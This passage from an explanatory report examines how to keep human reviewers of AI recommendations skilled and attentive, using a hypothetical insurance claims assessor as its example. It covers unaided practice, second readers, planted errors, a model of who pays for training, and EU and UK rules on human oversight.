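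A writing assistant could similarly offer one sentence for each side of an argument. The writer would then have to decide which she agrees with, rather than whether she agrees with a single suggestion. However, she would have twice as much to read and might still overlook ideas that neither sentence contains. The co-writing experiments did not test whether offering both sides would prevent the shift in opinion.

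### Protection that people don't want

People often dislike the designs that protect them from an AI's mistakes. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, though, people rated their wish to use the system only slightly lower with forcing (3.62 out of 5) than without it (3.78), a difference that chance could explain.

The dislike came mainly from people who enjoy effortful thinking. They rated forcing at 3.44 and immediate suggestions at 3.75, but forcing clearly improved their full decisions, including the substitute ingredient, when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking less did not mind the extra step, but it helped them less.

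In *Drag or Traction* (2026), researchers studied designers who used AI to generate ideas, and deliberately added friction by making some of the AI's output harder to use. One designer called this "like a game" and another found it "liberating", but a designer who had pasted the AI's ordinary output word for word rejected the friction outright. The paper concludes that those who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. It bases this on a few people's reactions, so it can't establish how common this is.

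Users' opinions are also a poor guide to which design works. In Ghosh's experiment, people rated doing both exercises as most helpful, but this did not make their judgements significantly more accurate than doing neither. In Zhi's experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups, even though their essays did. A company that keeps whichever interface users rate highest could therefore remove a useful safeguard. Su's locked chatbot is an encouraging exception, since the people who tried it worked harder without being less satisfied.

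Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision a lot. This would annoy people less and avoid slowing them down when the AI is probably right, but it depends on the system detecting the cases it may get wrong. If the claims system classifies a slow leak as a burst pipe with high confidence, it will not trigger the step that makes the assessor think first. Letting her choose when to use that step wouldn't solve this, because she has no reason to turn it on for a file that looks routine.

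## Work practices and laws that keep people able to decide

The claims assessor's employer decides how much time she has per file and whether she practises judging photographs, and a better screen can't provide either. Employers can schedule work without AI, limit caseloads and test whether reviewers still catch errors, though researchers have tried few of these measures on people who review AI. The law mostly requires that reviewers be allowed to override the system, but it is harder to ensure that they can tell when they should.

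### Practice without the AI

Airlines have long scheduled practice for their pilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that errors in flying by hand had increased and that continuous use of autopilots does not reinforce pilots' manual skills. It encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low and to include manual flying in training. That advice is voluntary, but US regulations require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

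An insurer could do something similar by having the assessor settle her first five files each day without AI. What she practises matters as well as how often. In the simulator study, airline pilots' ability to control the aircraft held up well, but their ability to keep track of its position did not, so routine hand-flying may exercise the skill that needs practice least. The assessor should spend her unaided time on photographs instead of letters. Some of the files should be hard, because easy practice won't prepare her for the cases the AI gets wrong.

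Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this, and their results conflict. Doctors in both Poland and Japan alternated between working with and without AI, but unassisted detection fell only in Poland. Neither study compared alternation with using AI all the time, so they don't show whether rotation helped.

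Newcomers need practice before they rely on AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions institutions that require a minimum number of unaided cases before granting access to AI, and others that grant access in stages. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. These rules give beginners some of the trial and error they would miss if AI gave them the answer, but nobody yet knows how many unaided cases are enough.

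### Caseload limits and second readers

US law limits a person who reads cervical smears by hand to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also have someone re-examine at least 10% of the cases that the first reader judged normal, which can reveal errors where nobody has raised a concern. An insurer could similarly recheck some of the files on which the assessor and the AI agreed.

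Whether a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 claims right. Each reviewer catches 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Who can override the AI | Errors corrected | Correct answers changed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 | 45 | 15 |
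| Either of two reviewers | 84 | 88 | −4 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 36 | 2 | 34 |

Giving either reviewer a veto catches the most errors but makes the decisions slightly worse overall. A veto may still be the right choice where one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Requiring agreement produces more accurate decisions in this example, but it lets through 64 of the AI's 100 errors.

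Having two people assess a claim is a weak safeguard if their judgments aren't independent. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Two people looking at the same recommendation may therefore provide little more protection than one. The second assessor should judge the claim before seeing either the AI's answer or the first assessor's.

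### Planted errors and accountability

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airport security partly addresses this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards.

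Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for AI and call the planted errors "canaries". An insurer would slip known errors into the system's recommendations, and could give a reviewer who missed one a break or retraining. Planting errors also makes them more frequent, which may keep reviewers looking, although the search experiment suggests that a few a month would not be enough. The planted errors must resemble the AI's real mistakes, and someone has to remove them before they reach a customer.

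Reviewers also need a reason to check the system's recommendations. In another simulated flight experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias. The insurer does nearly the opposite when it counts files per day and asks the assessor for a reason only when she disagrees with the system. But if it holds her responsible for accuracy and still allows her only forty seconds per file, it puts her in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for errors she had little chance to catch.

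Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 practices for people who oversee AI agents but test none of them. They cite sources for many of the practices, but a source may show only that the problem exists, not that the practice works. The table lists the main practices and the evidence on each.

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Tested in short experiments: people followed fewer wrong suggestions, with little change in overall accuracy |
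| Answering questions about a plan's assumptions | Tested on AI plans, with unclear results |
| Training in critical evaluation | Tested in the flight simulation with crews: people followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unreported events |
| Rewarding careful review instead of volume | Partly tested, in the accountability experiment |
| Planted errors | Used in airport security; proposed for AI agents |
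| Unaided practice and rotation | Proposed; indirect and conflicting evidence |
| Breaks and shared shifts | Proposed; supported by older research on vigilance |
| Separating reviewers from people who benefit from approval | Proposed |
| Tracking review times and override rates | Proposed; based on research into other systems |
| Tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
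| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested |

Override rates are hard to interpret because fatigue can raise or lower them, depending on which response takes less effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who receive too many computer alerts. Tired clinicians tend to dismiss alerts, while tired people approving an agent's actions tend to accept them.

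Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance. They also warn that people may start working towards the measure instead of the goal. Assessors who know that catching planted errors affects their pay may reject anything slightly odd.

### Who pays for practice

Scheduling practice immediately makes work slower or less accurate, and it benefits the employer only if the AI later fails and the worker is still there. Singh and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically over two periods. In their model, the AI does the task better than the worker when it functions, but sometimes it fails completely and she has to work alone.

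Let α be the share of tasks the AI gets right when it functions, s the worker's unaided share, and π the chance that the AI fails. The firm chooses her engagement h, from 0 (the AI does everything) to 1 (she is fully involved). With δ for her influence on the result, output is:

- α − δh(α − s) when the AI functions;
- s when it fails.

Engagement lowers output while the AI functions, because she is worse at the task. It also changes her skill, which in the next period becomes:

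s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Here γ is the rate at which unused skill fades and φ is the rate at which she learns. The model assumes she learns most when the AI usually works but sometimes fails, since she needs both good examples and practice on her own.

An insurer might use an AI that gets 80 claims in 100 right but fails 10% of the time, alongside an assessor who gets 60 right alone. With invented values of δ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, full engagement would mean 9 fewer correct claims in 100 now. In the next period, the assessor would get about 61 claims in 100 right alone, compared with 55 if the insurer had left everything to the AI. But the insurer will need her only one time in ten, so the gain of six correct claims is worth about 0.6 per 100. Because this is much less than the 9 lost now, the insurer will not choose full engagement.

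In general, a firm whose workers cannot leave invests in their skill only if:

βπ₂(φπ₁ + γ) > δ

where β is the weight it gives to the future and the subscripts mark the two periods. This is a minimum, because the firm must also pay more skilled workers higher wages. Singh and colleagues illustrate a firm that does invest, but their example has an AI that fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second. If it failed equally often in both periods and their other figures stayed the same, the firm would stop investing once the failure rate dropped below about 14%.

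A reliable AI also makes skill harder to keep. The minimum engagement that prevents a decline is γ/(φπ + γ). With the same learning and fading rates, that is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. Five unaided files out of sixty would fall far short of either level. The learning and fading rates are assumed, not measured, so the percentages don't measure how much practice real assessors need, but they show that a token amount may not be enough.

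The main result is that workers' ability to change jobs affects who gets the practice. If workers can't leave, the firm invests most in the least skilled, who have the most to gain and whose skill is cheapest to build. If they can move between two firms that pay the same wages, each firm also tries to attract them by offering the chance to learn. This favours workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, because a further gain is worth more to them and involving them reduces output less. Mobility can therefore leave newcomers with the least practice. When workers care little about what a job teaches them, mobility reduces investment overall, since a firm gets no return on a worker's skill once the worker leaves.

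Singh and colleagues present a theoretical model without data, and two of its assumptions limit how far it applies to the assessor. First, it assumes that the AI's failures are obvious, so it leaves out plausible wrong answers that only a skilled reviewer would catch. Second, it assumes that involving a less skilled worker always lowers output while the AI functions, but the radiologists at Northwell improved on a very accurate AI. Where reviewers catch plausible errors, their skill improves results every day, so the employer has a stronger reason to maintain it.

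When an employer won't pay to keep its workers skilled, someone else has to pay or require the employer to. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers pay for training that is useful to any employer by accepting lower wages, and they might do the same for a job that keeps them skilled. A regulator can instead make all employers bear the cost. Every American airline has to meet the 90-day rule for its pilots, so none can undercut the others by ignoring it.

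### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

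These duties do not apply yet. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed it.

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that buys a system in 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14.

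Annex III probably would not cover the water-damage system, because it includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the duty on providers and neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. They also think a requirement to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. The evidence on warnings supports them, since people who knew that a writing assistant was biased still shifted towards its views. A provider could add a notice about automation bias to the claims screen, but the assessor would still have only forty seconds per file.

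The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Any one of them can therefore block it, which makes sense if a false match is worse than a missed one. But their checks will hardly be independent if they all see the system's answer first. Lawmakers can also waive the rule for police, migration and border control, where a false match can deprive someone of their freedom.

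Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts some decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains that the restriction covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation might therefore hope to avoid it by adding a person who approves every decision.

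In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court made it harder to avoid Article 22's limits on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could escape Article 22 because the bank took the last step, and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

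The ruling is based on actual influence rather than formal roles, and displacement also depends on actual influence. But the ruling doesn't define "strongly", and a careful bank with an accurate score would also refuse most low scorers.

Article 22 may change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states no longer included a proposal to weaken it. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next.

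In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office gives more practical guidance. Reviewers must take an active part and not routinely apply the system's recommendations. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it along with other relevant factors. If they routinely agree and cannot show that they really assessed the output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since written the test of "meaningful human involvement" into law, but also allows solely automated decisions in more situations, with safeguards. It is doubtful that the assessor's approvals meet this standard, whatever her job description says.

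### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the policy scholar Ben Green, reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All expect people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that research shows people mostly can't, because they defer to wrong advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart.

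He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer concerns about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, who then takes the blame when the algorithm fails. Article 22 gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer, since doing so can remove a decision from its scope.

Green would instead make institutions responsible for justifying, before they adopt an algorithm, why they should use one at all. They would also have to show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In Robodebt the method itself was at fault, so having a person check each letter might have changed little, but a public review could have stopped the scheme.

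Defenders of oversight can reply that poor average results don't show that people are incapable. The Northwell radiologists, experts who could read the scans themselves, improved on their AI. Sterz and colleagues, whose research Mitchell and colleagues draw on, hold that oversight works when reviewers are competent, want to do it well, and work where good reviewing is rewarded. In many of the experiments that went badly, people had none of these advantages.

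People can also handle cases that approval in advance can't. An algorithm that passed its review may be applied to a situation nobody tested, and a customer with an unusual story needs someone who can listen to it. The tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt did so in individual cases he heard, but the department was free to ignore him, which supports Green's view that oversight has to bind the institution.

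The two positions are compatible on the main practical point, because Green would let agencies keep people in decisions but require proof that a reviewer helps before an agency relies on one. His proposal concerns governments, and a public vote on every insurer's software would be impractical. But a regulator could ask an insurer for the same proof, and ask again when the system or the caseload changes.

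### What an organisation could measure

The proof would need figures for how well reviewers work without AI, how many of the AI's errors they catch, and how many of its correct answers they wrongly change.

The insurer could measure unassisted performance by giving each assessor a set of old claims every few months, with the AI switched off. It should use claims whose true cause later became clear, and include some unfamiliar types of damage. For comparison, it also needs test results from before it introduced the AI and from assessors who don't yet have it.

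Planted errors give a quick estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate for an individual. An assessor who catches 14 out of 20 has a rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. If ten assessors together catch 140 out of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The insurer could therefore use the pooled rate to assess how well errors are caught across its caseload long before it had enough data to evaluate any one assessor fairly.

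Planted errors cover only the mistakes someone thought to plant. To find others, independent assessors would have to rejudge a random sample of real files without seeing the AI's answer or the original decision. Suppose that, by their judgments, the AI was right in 360 of 400 files and wrong in 40. If the original assessors corrected 22 of the 40 errors and wrongly changed 9 of the 360 correct answers, their review produced a net gain of 13 correct decisions.

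The insurer has to read these figures together. If its assessors start catching 80% of the AI's errors instead of 55%, they would correct 32 of the 40. But if they did so by becoming more suspicious of every answer, and wrongly changed 10% of the correct ones, they would introduce 36 new errors, and customers would be better off with the AI's decisions alone.
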